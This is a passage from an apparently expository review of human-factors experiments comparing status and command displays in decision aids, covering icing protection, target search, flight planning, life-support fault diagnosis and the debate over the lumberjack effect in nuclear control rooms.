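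*Development, Implementation, and Pilot Evaluation of a Model-Driven Envelope Protection System* (Martos, Ranaudo and colleagues, 2014) describes the displays and a simulator test with 29 flying instructors. Markers beside the airspeed scale and brackets on the angle-of-attack display showed the safe range. Messages about degraded pitch, roll or yaw control appeared in amber once the control had lost half of its normal effect and in red once it had lost three quarters. Other messages warned that the flap setting was too high to climb safely if an engine failed.

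ICEPro combined descriptions with limits. "Pitch degraded" describes a condition, while a flap limit is an instruction to reduce the flaps. The test compared 15 pilots who had all of these cues with 14 who had ordinary displays, so it measured the cues' combined effect, not the effect of each one.

The researchers planned to train pilots only briefly, but when two NASA test pilots tried the task, it was so hard that a crash was likely with either display, largely by chance. The researchers therefore gave every participant about an hour and a half of practice, including recovery from stalls with an iced aircraft. Each pilot then flew three approaches through cloud with a failed ice-protection system. At about 100 feet the controller ordered the pilot to abandon the landing, and an engine failed as the pilot added power. The pitch controls sometimes required 90 to 100 pounds of force.

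Pilots with the cues had significantly fewer wing stalls severe enough to trigger the stick pusher, a device that forces the nose down. They also had significantly fewer tail-stall upsets, and after a first upset they were at less risk of losing control. Their workload did not measurably increase.

This looks much more favourable than the Illinois result, but the test was easier for the aid because the researchers did not deliberately give pilots wrong cues. It therefore measured the benefit of mostly correct information and left out the harm of errors. The pilots had also practised with the displays and with the ice. A fair comparison is with the accurate messages in the Illinois experiment, which also reduced stalls. Ranaudo, in *Real-time Methods to Reduce In-flight Icing Hazards*, recommended testing the system in flight, where turbulence would make its estimates less dependable than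 in the simulator.

During development, ICEPro's estimates could not keep up with the rapid changes in airflow during a stall, and it produced spurious warnings that disappeared once the aircraft was steady again. Martos and colleagues therefore removed its caution and warning messages during a stall and the recovery from it, leaving only the stall warning, the speed markers and the angle-of-attack brackets. They also smoothed the icing estimate behind the markers and brackets so that sudden changes had little effect on it. This problem bears directly on the advice to use commands in a stall, because a command display would have had to base its recovery instructions on the aircraft's least reliable readings, when the pilot had the least time to check them.

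## Laboratory experiments on identifying targets, planning flights and diagnosing faults

Researchers have also compared forms of advice for identifying aircraft, searching for targets, routing flights around storms and repairing a simulated life-support system, all tasks in which mistakes are less serious than in icing. The results vary more than the icing study would suggest, partly because the aids took over different parts of the work.

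### Identifying aircraft

Crocoll and Coury ran the earliest of these comparisons in 1990, about a decade before the icing study. They had 32 people identify aircraft with no aid, with a status display, with a recommendation, or with both the display and the recommendation. All three forms of aid saved time. When the aid was wrong, the group with only the status display did best.

The group with both kinds of information had everything the status group had, but wrong advice still hurt them more. The lack of a description to check was therefore not the only reason wrong commands did extra harm. Showing the diagnosis next to the instruction was not enough to remove that harm on this task, though in theory it looked like an easy fix.

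This could happen in at least two ways. People may have read the recommendation, acted on it and ignored the status line. If so, it might help to hold the recommendation back until the user has recorded an identification. Or they may have read both messages and taken their agreement as confirmation, although a single misidentification by the aid would make both wrong. In that case, users would need to understand that the two messages are one piece of evidence. The experiment does not separate these possibilities. Its groups were also small (eight people each, if the groups were equal), so the direction of the result deserves more weight than its size.

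### Searching for targets

A search experiment that Galster, Bolia and Parasuraman reported in 2002 seems to support information over instructions even more strongly. Its 24 participants looked for targets with a cue to the target's location, a "fire/no fire" cue, or both, and the cues were right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. The location cue helped at all three levels of reliability, but the "fire/no fire" cue hardly helped.

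Part of the explanation may be that a location cue can be very useful at a reliability that would make a "fire/no fire" cue useless. Suppose a target could be in any of 20 places and a person inspects them one at a time. Without a cue, finding it takes 10.5 inspections on average. If a cue is right half the time, and the person checks the cued place first and then the other 19 if necessary, the average falls to 6. It falls to 4 if the cue is right 70% of the time and to 2 if it is right 90% of the time. A "fire/no fire" cue that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, assuming the two answers are equally common.

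A wrong location cue is also cheap to discover. The person looks, finds nothing and moves on. A wrong "fire" offers no such correction, because checking it means finding the target, which is the work the person wanted to avoid. (A location cue could still do harm if something at the cued place looked enough like a target for the person to stop searching.)

A cue to location is probably not a status display in the sense that "tailplane ice" is. It directs attention without identifying what is there, much like the strip of light that the Illinois designers planned for the onset of icing. In the four-stage scheme, it helps with gathering information, whereas a status display reports the result of an analysis. An arrow could even be read as an instruction ("look here"). A message such as "target present" would have been closer to a status display, but in a task where people fire at every target,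 it differs very little from "fire". The experiment shows that help with finding targets was more useful than help with deciding what to do, on a task where finding them was presumably the hard part. It is weak evidence about whether an aid that has already analysed the situation should also recommend an action.

### Why a more reliable aid can make each error worse

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman ran a more direct comparison in 2007. Eighteen people made decisions in a simulated military command-and-control task. They used one form of information support and three forms of decision support, at two levels of reliability. All the aids improved performance when their advice was accurate. When the advice was wrong, decision support reduced accuracy more than information support did, but only at the higher level of reliability. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences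 of Automated Decision Aids*, report that this loss was greatest when the aid recommended a specific decision as the best one.

It may seem odd that the extra harm appeared with the better aid. A simple model of checking shows how it could. Let t be the time a check takes and s the time a person saves by catching a wrong message. If a check always catches the error, it pays on average when

(1 − r) · s > t, or equivalently r < 1 − t/s

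where r is the aid's reliability. Suppose that catching an error saves 60 seconds. Checking a status message takes 5 seconds, and checking an instruction takes 15, because the user first has to work out which condition the instruction assumes. Checking a status message is then worthwhile up to a reliability of about 92%, but checking an instruction is worthwhile only up to 75%.

Sensible users would check both kinds of message from an aid that is right 60% of the time. At 80% they would check status messages and accept instructions, and at 95% they would accept both. The two displays would differ only in the middle range. If the more reliable condition in Rovira and colleagues' experiment fell in that range and the less reliable one fell below it, the model predicts the pattern they found. People could behave this way without doing the calculation, simply by checking less after several checks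 in a row find no errors.

On this account, some of what looks like automation bias is a reasonable saving of effort. It also means that harm per error is a poor guide to which aid is better overall, because a more reliable aid can do more harm when it fails but less in total. If an aid is wrong 40% of the time and each error lowers the chance of a correct decision by 20 percentage points, the average reduction is 8 points. If a better aid is wrong 20% of the time and each error lowers the chance by 30 points, the average reduction is 6 points.

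With only 18 participants, a difference that appears at one level of reliability and not at the other could easily be partly due to chance. But the finding fits the earlier caution about the break-even rule, that people may check instructions less just as the aid approaches the reliability at which a designer might choose commands.

### Planning a route around a storm

Unlike an aircraft identification, which is either right or wrong, a flight plan has to be judged on several criteria at once. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, on four flights whose planned routes ran into bad weather. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning aid, with ten pilots per version.

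In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a map and the software calculated fuel, arrival time and suitable altitudes. This is close to a status display, since the software showed the consequences of the pilot's plan but proposed no route. In the request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. In the automatic version, the software proposed a route as soon as the case began. Pilots with this version still had all the other tools and the same weather data, so they received a recommendation as well as a description, as did one of Crocoll and Coury's groups.

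The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, tested whether a poor suggestion from the software would mislead pilots. The software treated the weather forecast as certain. With its default limits of no turbulence and no rain, it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that might well merge. If it had allowed light turbulence and light rain, it would have proposed a better route to the west. One of the ten sketching pilots chose the poor eastern route, compared with three of the ten who could request a route and four of the ten who received one automatically.

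Layton and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a design can induce 40% of pilots to choose a poor plan. One of the ten pilots given no suggestion chose the same route, so the design could account for at most 30 percentage points. Even if the versions had no effect, a gap at least as large as that between one and four would appear between groups of ten about 30% of the time.

The pilots' working methods are better evidence. On the first flight, nine of the ten pilots in each of the two groups with computer-generated routes took the computer's path north of a storm. Only two of the ten sketching pilots did, and six others stayed further from the weather, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Both choices were reasonable. The sketching pilots built their routes leg by leg, so they had to zoom in where the direct path ran close to the storm, and there many of them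 asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who received a finished route did not consider this. They tended to look at the route on the national map, see that it cleared the storm and accept it.

A recommendation can therefore do harm by removing an occasion when the user would have had doubts. This explanation differs from those based on missing diagnoses and on checks that take effort. The weather data were easy to read on the screen, but nothing in the task drew the pilot's attention to the relevant part.

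The pilots who accepted the bad route did look for alternatives, but they held them to a stricter standard than the computer's route, which was already on the screen. On the San Antonio flight, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of those who could request a route. Several drew the western route but rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast near the end. They then returned to the computer's route without asking how certain the weather around it was. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Because of this behaviour, Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" too shallow a label.

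The automatic proposals also helped pilots avoid inefficient routes. On the second flight, four of the ten sketching pilots went south around a storm, into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer than going north. Three of the sketching pilots had never looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots with access to computer-generated routes, 19 went north. On the San Antonio flight, one sketching pilot flew all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Automatic proposals prevented fairly common, modest losses but may have raised the risk of a rarer and more dangerous mistake. Which version is best depends on how much extra fuel an airline would burn to avoid one flight between two severe storms, which cannot be determined from the experiment.

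The last flight shows another limit of recommending a single route. A storm near Dallas was moving slowly north, and the shortest way around it was also to the north. A third of the pilots went south, which used about 2% more fuel and took three minutes longer, and considered the extra safety worth it. Software that looks for the shortest acceptable route makes that trade-off for the pilot. Layton and colleagues suggest showing the best route on each side of the storm and letting the pilot choose, though they warn that people may fixate on the options offered and miss a better one.

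### Diagnosing faults in a life-support system

Manzey and colleagues focused their first experiment on the step from diagnosis to action. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system, which could malfunction in nine ways. When an alarm came on, the student had to find the cause, order the matching repair from a menu and control the affected part by hand during the 60-second repair.

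The researchers divided the students into four groups of 14. The first had no aid. The second received a diagnosis from the software, and the third received a diagnosis and a list of the actions to take. The fourth received both and, once the student confirmed them, the software carried out the actions. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and the next one incorrectly.

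When the aid misdiagnosed a fault, six of the 14 students who had the diagnosis alone followed it, compared with seven of those who also had the list of actions and five of those whose aid could act for them. Without an aid, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly. Wrong advice did a great deal of harm, but listing the actions did not measurably add to it. The list also did not save time in identifying faults, which took students an average of 28.3 seconds with the diagnosis alone and 28.5 seconds with the list.

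This conflicts with Crocoll and Coury, who found that a recommendation did harm even when people also had the status display. One reason may be that the aid's mistake in the fault task was in the diagnosis, which every aided group saw. Each diagnosis corresponded to one repair in the menu, so a student who believed the wrong diagnosis would order the wrong repair with or without a list. The list mostly helped students control the system during the repair, after they had made the choice that the researchers counted as an error.

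The groups were also too small to rule out a substantial difference. By a standard calculation, a result of six versus seven out of 14 is compatible with the list raising the share of people misled by about 40 percentage points or lowering it by about 30. Each student also faced only one wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues summarise earlier experiments on essentially the same task, which used an aid that gave a diagnosis and suggested actions. In one, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and in another, 75% did.

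Even so, the aid was worth having. When it was right, students with it ordered the correct repair almost every time, compared with about 91% for those without it. When it was wrong, 57% of aided students still got the repair right, compared with 93% of unaided ones. The break-even rule puts the reliability needed to beat no aid at

r* = (93 − 57) / [(100 − 91) + (93 − 57)] = 0.80

The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in 19, or 95%, so students who had it ordered the correct repair about 98% of the time overall. The break-even figure is close to the 83% from the icing experiment, probably by coincidence. If the aid had often been wrong, students would surely have treated it differently.

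### What people did when they checked

The fault simulator is especially useful for studying how people check advice. Readings appeared only when the student clicked on them and disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers had a record of every check. They also knew which readings a student needed to confirm each diagnosis.

Students looked at about 93% of the necessary readings on average, far more than the phrase "automation bias" might suggest, with no clear difference between the aids. Over time, the only readings they stopped checking were those that were useful but not essential. They checked less when checking was laborious. They looked at almost 98% of what they needed for the simplest faults, but about 91% for the hardest, which also required trying out a control to see what happened. The students whose aid could act for them skipped the most steps on those hard faults. They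 were also the quickest to order repairs, at about 21 seconds, though their diagnoses were the same as everyone else's.

Yet checking the readings did not reliably protect students from error. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to refute it. Students who caught the error, unlike those who missed it, spent longer than usual on each reading when the numbers did not fit the diagnosis.

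A second experiment by Manzey and colleagues looked at what these people had taken in. It used 88 students and only the aid that could act for them. Once a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student answered questions about what the readings had shown. Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not report the readings correctly. Three of those four said that a flow of nitrogen was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, when it had been much too low. Manzey and colleagues compare these errors to looking without seeing. Only one student followed the aid despite knowing that the evidence contradicted it.

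This weakens the argument that status displays are safer because people can check them. The students had a description, the evidence and an instruction to compare the two, and some still saw what the description had led them to expect. A diagnosis may encourage this, since it implies what each reading ought to be. If so, counting clicks or requiring users to open a chart before they accept advice would give false reassurance that they had taken in the evidence. It might be better to ask users for the reading ("what is the nitrogen flow?"), because they cannot answer correctly without taking it in.

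Seeing the aid fail made more difference. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before. The early failure sharply reduced their trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking stayed nearly complete even after their trust recovered.

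The number of correct diagnoses before the critical failure had no significant effect. Five students out of 44 made the error after 20 correct diagnoses, and six out of 44 made it after five. This suggests that how much people check an aid may depend more on whether they have seen it fail, or only heard that it can, than on how long its good record is. A highly reliable aid may be dangerous partly because many of its users will not have seen it fail before the first serious error.

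In an earlier experiment, led by Reichenbach and published in 2011, the same three researchers used the simulator to test whether tired people rely more on an aid. Thirty-two engineering students worked one session during the day and another in the early morning after more than 20 hours awake. Half received only diagnoses, and half had an aid that could also carry out the repair procedure. In the second session, which was the daytime one for half of the students, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis after 36 correct ones.

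Seven of the 16 students who encountered the error by day followed it, but only one of the 16 who encountered it at night did. Sleepy students took longer to check (22.7 seconds compared with 19.6) and opened more of the necessary readings (97% compared with 92%). They seem to have known that they were impaired and compensated for it, but they rated the work as more effortful and responded more slowly on a side task as the night went on. People who have more to do at once might not be able to compensate in this way.

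The type of aid again made no significant difference to how many people followed the wrong diagnosis, but with about eight students for each combination of aid and time of day, only a very large difference would have shown. The experiment also compared a diagnosis with an aid that performs the repair, so it did not test a command that a person carries out. The seven daytime students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened only 61.5% of the readings they needed, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them. Those seven seem to have been misled because they neglected to check, whereas most of those misled in the later 2012 group comparison had looked at everything. People are evidently misled in both ways, and the experiments are too small to show which is more common.

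### Where the results agree and where they differ

The table sets out what each experiment compared and what happened.

| Experiment | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury | 32 | Status, recommendation, or both | With wrong advice, status alone did best |
| Galster, Bolia and Parasuraman | 24 | Location cue, "fire/no fire" cue, or both | Location cue helped at every reliability; action cue hardly helped |
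| Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman | 18 | Information support or decision support | With wrong advice, decision support cost more accuracy, but only at the higher reliability |
| Layton and colleagues | 30 | Weather data with or without a proposed route | 4 of 10 took the poor route when the software proposed it, 1 of 10 when they sketched |
| Manzey and colleagues, group comparison | 56 | Diagnosis with or without a list of actions | 7 of 14 followed the wrong diagnosis with the list, 6 of 14 without |
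| Sleep-loss experiment | 32 | Diagnosis alone or with automatic repair | No significant difference between aids |

No experiment in the table found that wrong commands did clearly less harm than wrong descriptions, and several found that they did more, as the icing study had. The evidence for extra harm is strongest in the two military tasks and weaker in the fault simulator. This may be because every aided student in the simulator had a diagnosis, could call up decisive evidence and was told to use it. Another possible reason is that, at 95% reliability, the checking model predicts people will accept descriptions as readily as commands. But click records show that the students kept checking both, which is evidence against that explanation.

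In the fault simulator, the user's circumstances mattered more than the form of the advice. Adding a list of actions raised the share of people misled from 43% to 50%, a difference that could easily be chance. Seeing one earlier failure cut the share from about 20% to 5%, and a night without sleep cut it from 44% to 6%. Showing trainees a few convincing errors is easy and would help with either type of display.

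A wrong diagnosis with no instruction also misled students 43% of the time, on a fault that almost everyone without an aid got right. A designer who removes the instruction from a display but leaves a confident diagnosis may therefore leave most of the problem unsolved.

### Random assignment and real operators

These experiments provide good evidence of cause. When researchers assign people to displays at random, skilled or cautious people are not systematically more likely to get one display. The researchers also decide when the aid is wrong. In records from working systems, an aid tends to fail on difficult cases, where people without an aid would often fail too, so it is hard to tell how many errors the aid caused. In the fault simulator, the unaided group's results showed that the critical fault was easy to identify, so the aid's wrong diagnosis is the most likely reason that so many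 aided students missed it.

These experiments are a much weaker guide to experts with a lot at stake. The students in the fault experiments had spent at most a few sessions with the system before the aid failed, and they received a fixed payment (€70 in the 2012 experiments) for completing the study. If they ordered the wrong repair, the only consequence was some trouble with a simulated capsule. A control-room operator who could lose a job or a life might look more carefully at a reading that does not fit. That operator might also have seen the aid be right several thousand times. Manzey and colleagues note that such effects normally develop over months and years, but a laboratory has to compress them into a few hours.

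Layton's airline pilots were experts, and some still accepted the route between the storms. But their session lasted three hours, half of it training on software they had never used, and no passengers were at risk. The study found no apparent relationship between performance and the amount or type of a pilot's flying experience. It was very unlikely to detect one, because only ten pilots used each version and none of them were novices.

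## Pooled results and the dispute over trained operators

Many of the experiments described so far were too small to support firm conclusions on their own. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They concluded that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

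### Ranking the automation and the results

Onnasch and colleagues gave an aid a higher rank if it covered a later stage, covered more stages or had more authority within a stage. Working without an aid always ranked zero. In the icing experiment, for example, the status display would rank one and the command display two.

The ranks give only an order, so they cannot show whether the step from no aid to a status display is larger than the step from a status display to a command display. They also cannot place a confident diagnosis above or below a tentative list of possible actions, because the diagnosis has more authority but the list belongs to a later stage. None of the 18 experiments compared two such displays, although designers may well have to.

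The original papers seldom reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the results by statistical significance. Two conditions received different ranks on an outcome if they differed significantly and tied ranks if they did not. To measure how well the ranking of the automation matched the ranking of the results, they used Kendall's tau, which compares the conditions two at a time. A pair is concordant if the condition with more automation ranks higher on the outcome, and discordant if it ranks lower. In the version that allows for tied outcomes,

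τ = (C − D) / √(N(N − T))

where C is the number of concordant pairs, D the number of discordant pairs, N the number of all pairs and T the number of pairs tied on the outcome. A value of +1 means that the outcome rose significantly with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every step. Suppose pilots with a command display did significantly better than both pilots with a status display and pilots with no aid, while those two groups did not differ. Two of the three pairs would be concordant and one tied, so τ = 2 / √(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

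The table gives the averages across experiments.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the aid works | 16 | +0.51 | < 0.001 |
| Performance after the aid breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as users rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The p-value is the probability of an average at least this far from zero, in the predicted direction, if automation made no difference. A two-sided test, which also allows for effects in the opposite direction, would roughly double these values. Only the benefit of a working aid would then have a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. One-sided tests are defensible here because the researchers had predicted the directions, but the evidence for automation's harmful effects is clearly weaker than the evidence for its benefit.

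Tau also measures how consistent an effect is, not how large it is. In the fault simulator, the difference of one student between the groups with and without a list of actions counts as a tie. If four students had been misled in one group and eight in the other, that would also have been a tie, because the difference is not significant with only 14 students per group. An experiment with two conditions can only produce a tau of −1, 0 or +1, so a single significant difference, however small, counts as a perfect correlation.

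A high tau may also be uninformative about the choice between status and command displays. The coefficient for Crocoll and Coury's aircraft identification experiment is +0.71, which is the value the formula gives if all three forms of aid beat no aid and did not differ from one another (3 / √(6 × 3)).

### The boundary between analysis and action

Onnasch and colleagues suspected that the trade-off was steepest between automation that analyses information and automation that selects an action, which is the boundary between status and command displays. Six of the 18 experiments compared automation on both sides of this boundary. In these, the average correlation with performance while the aid worked rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The researchers suggested that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, much as people remember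 words better when they produce the words themselves. They advised that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if working without the automation is a serious concern.

The figure of −0.90 is weaker support for status displays than its size suggests, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Both came from Manzey's group and used the same simulated life-support system with engineering students. Their coefficients were −0.82 and −1.00.

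The −1.00 comes from the sleep-loss experiment, which had no command display. In the only other experiment, some students had a diagnosis and a list of actions before they had to work alone. Its coefficient of −0.82 fits several patterns, including one in which only the students whose aid had acted for them did worse. The boundary is a reasonable hypothesis, but these two results provide little support for a design rule.

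### Breakdowns and wrong advice

The pooled measure of performance after failure covers cases where the aid broke down completely and people did the task by hand, which is a different problem from wrong advice. A pilot whose icing display goes blank may be out of practice, or may not have kept track of where the ice was, but knows there is no advice to follow. A pilot who reads "wing ice" when the ice is on the tail has been given a false belief about where it is.

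Status displays could be safer than command displays both when the aid breaks down and when it gives wrong advice. After a breakdown, users of a status display may do better because they have been choosing the actions themselves. When the advice is wrong, they may do better because they can check a description more easily than an instruction. Regular practice without the aid should help after a breakdown, but it would help with wrong advice only if it taught people to recognise the signs that contradict the aid.

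The pooled analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness, alongside results from questionnaires and tests of what people knew about the situation. But the experiments with the clearest evidence that wrong commands do extra harm did not contribute that evidence. A table in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) confirms that Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment supplied a figure only for performance while the aid worked. The same is true of Crocoll and Coury's experiment. Rovira and colleagues' military experiment supplied figures for performance with a working aid, a side task and workload. The figures for failure and awareness therefore omit the wrong-advice results of all three experiments, and the −0.34 does not summarize those results.

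If Onnasch and colleagues ranked the two displays separately, as their rules require, Sarter and Schroeder's coefficient of +1 means that pilots did significantly better with correct commands than with correct status messages on at least one measure. The case for commands depends on this advantage, but the abstract of the icing paper does not mention it, and the coefficient does not show how large it was.

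### How much of the evidence comes from experts

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to complex work. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. In these four experiments, the coefficients for performance while the aid worked were −0.82, 0, 0 and +1. Only one of the four, which tested air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and its coefficient was 0.

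These results give little support to the lumberjack effect among experts, but they are also poor evidence against it. One of the experiments had six participants and another had three in each automation condition. With so few people, a coefficient of 0 may mean only that the experiment could not detect a difference.

Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether degree of automation means much outside the laboratory. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they describe trying to rank six realistic nuclear scenarios by how much the machines did. They measured how often and for how long controllers, protection systems and automatic programs acted, and how often operators took over by hand. Almost any ranking was possible, depending on how they combined these measures. Several airlines had a similar difficulty with policies that put cockpit automation on a single scale, because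 pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions separately.

This is a good reason to distrust a single score for a whole plant or cockpit. It is less of a problem for a comparison between "tailplane ice" and "retract the flaps", where the experimenter changes only one message.

### The nuclear simulator experiment

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. They used data from a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway that was not designed to test the effect. Eight three-operator crews each worked at four degrees of automation. The lowest was carrying out procedures by hand, and the other three added increasing amounts of help from a computerised procedure system.

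In each scenario, the crew spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system, opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue because the relief system was not in the required state. The right response was to close a separate block valve, which would stop the plant losing coolant and cooling too fast. A further disturbance and an automatic reactor shutdown then brought the relief system into use again, so the crew had to deal with the stuck valve more than once.

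The degree of automation did not significantly affect response time, workload or how well crews handled the fault. Awareness of the situation rose with more automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. This trend (p = 0.01) accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores.

Jamieson and Skraaning also report an earlier experiment in a French nuclear simulator. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient (p < 0.014) but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after failures. The experiment therefore showed the benefit of the lumberjack effect without the harm. However, the participants were mostly engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. If each participant worked in all three conditions, the published statistics also imply that there were only six, so any harm would have had to be very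 large to show up.

### Did the aid fail?

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues made five criticisms of the Halden experiment. The most important is that the fault was in a valve, while the procedure system kept working. They argued that a proper test would have made the system unavailable or had it make errors, such as suggesting a wrong step. Crews with a working aid might even be expected to handle a plant fault better when the aid does more.

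This criticism rules out using the experiment to choose between status and command displays. The crews never had to decide whether to believe a false message, so the experiment cannot show whether licensed operators resist one better than students do. The criticism has less force for the pooled measure of breakdowns, because the procedure system stopped partway through the task and left the crew to solve the problem. From the crew's point of view, that is a kind of breakdown. The crews still had the plant's other displays and procedures, but an operator whose aid has gone blank has them too.

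Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment had no measure of routine performance, which Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged in their paper. Without one, the experiment could not show a trade-off between better routine performance and worse performance after a failure, but it could still test half of the prediction, that crews with more automation handle failures worse.

The two objections are connected, because it is unclear whether the crews' response to the valve counts as routine or failure performance. In both of their 2018 publications, Jamieson and Skraaning listed the experiment's null result under routine performance and gave no result for failure, but their 2020 abstract describes a null result for failure performance. The data appear to be the same, and the change is understandable, since the valve had failed but the aid had not. Still, the change suggests that this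 scenario does not fit either category well.

### What the crews knew and how they felt

The researchers measured awareness by having operators rate, at the end of each scenario, how important various plant readings had been, and comparing their ratings with those of experts. According to Wickens and colleagues, this partly measures general knowledge of the plant. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. In standard tests of awareness, operators answer questions about the current state of the system, often while the simulation is paused.

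The distinction is sound, and it matters for decision aids. A pilot who rates the location of the ice as very important may still be wrong about where it is. But general knowledge alone cannot explain why the scores rose with automation, because the same crews worked under all four conditions with the same knowledge. Automation may have helped them see which readings mattered in that scenario. That would be a benefit, but it is not evidence that they kept better track of the readings.

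Jamieson and Skraaning replied that no measure of awareness is well validated for process control, and that the pooled analysis had accepted very indirect measures, including errors in following wrong advice. Their complaint about double standards is fair and weakens both the criticism and the pooled figure of −0.29, but it does not make the Halden measure any better.

The operators' ratings were closer to the lumberjack prediction. With more automation, they reported poorer cooperation with the system and more difficulty staying involved in the task, and both effects were statistically significant. Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the ratings might reflect unfamiliarity with new automation or a dislike of it. Either is possible, but operators may also have noticed that they were losing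 track and compensated with extra effort, as the tired students in the fault simulator seem to have done. In that case, the ratings would be an early sign of problems that could appear when a crew has no effort to spare.

### Were eight crews enough?

Wickens and colleagues' remaining criticism was that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. Using the same crews in every condition helps, because it removes stable differences in skill between crews from the comparison. But by a standard calculation for comparing two conditions, eight crews give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual changes. That is a large effect, and a smaller but important one could easily be missed.

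Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They reanalysed the results with data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, and again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They reported that this analysis had a 94% chance of detecting a real effect (its statistical power).

The reanalysis makes a large effect much less likely. But statistical power depends on the size of the effect being sought, and extra scenarios do not make up for a narrow range of crews. A confidence interval for the difference in response time would be more useful than another p-value. A plant designer could conclude that automation had done little harm in this task if the interval ruled out delays of more than a few seconds, but not if it included delays of several minutes.

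The crews also met a stuck valve in every scenario. After the first, they had good reason to watch for another, and in the fault simulator one early failure of the aid sharply reduced later errors. Varying the order of the conditions would stop this from favouring one degree of automation, but the later stuck valves would still not surprise the crews. The results therefore apply best to crews who expect trouble. The lumberjack effect should instead be strongest when an aid has worked for years.

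Not all the results from nuclear tasks favour Jamieson and Skraaning either. Researchers in Hunan, China, reported in 2021 that highly automated emergency procedures improved performance and reduced workload but lowered awareness of the situation.

### The argument over what counts as failure

Neither side changed its main position after 2020. In a 2021 NASA lecture, *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens again presented the lumberjack effect as a general account of imperfect automation. Skraaning and Jamieson turned to the definition of failure in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argued that definitions can be too narrow or too broad to explain how people respond, and used three aviation incidents to challenge the narrow one. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed in 2009, the automation put the crew in serious trouble by acting on false sensor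 data, even though its software had not broken down.

The paper drew fifteen commentaries in a special issue. One defender of the lumberjack effect conceded that the stuck valve resembled many real automation failures, but maintained most of the other criticisms of the experiment. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to go further by placing failures within the whole system of people and machines. In their reply, Jamieson and Skraaning opposed broadening the term "automation failure" to cover every bad outcome, because experimenters could not then test it.

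Critics also pointed to accident records. In one list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, 58% involved crews who had lost awareness or were no longer closely involved in controlling the aircraft. Trained pilots can therefore have these problems too. But because the list contains only flights on which something went wrong, it cannot be used to determine how often the same automation prevented an accident, or whether less automation would have been safer.

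When a decision aid fails, what the user sees matters more than the cause. A faulty ice sensor and a programming error can both produce the message "wing ice", and the pilot has to judge that message the same way in either case. A blank display or a procedure that stops at an unfinished step gives the pilot much more warning of a failure. The broader definition rightly includes bad sensor data, but it can also group an aid that stops working with one that gives a wrong message with no sign of a fault. The Halden experiment tested only an aid that stopped.

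An experiment could compare the two displays with trained operators by giving licensed crews a procedure system that occasionally shows the wrong valve as stuck or displays a command to close the wrong block valve. Crews using the system would first need to see a long run of correct messages, and other crews would have to work without it throughout. Neither side of the dispute has reported such an experiment.

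## Commands in working cockpits

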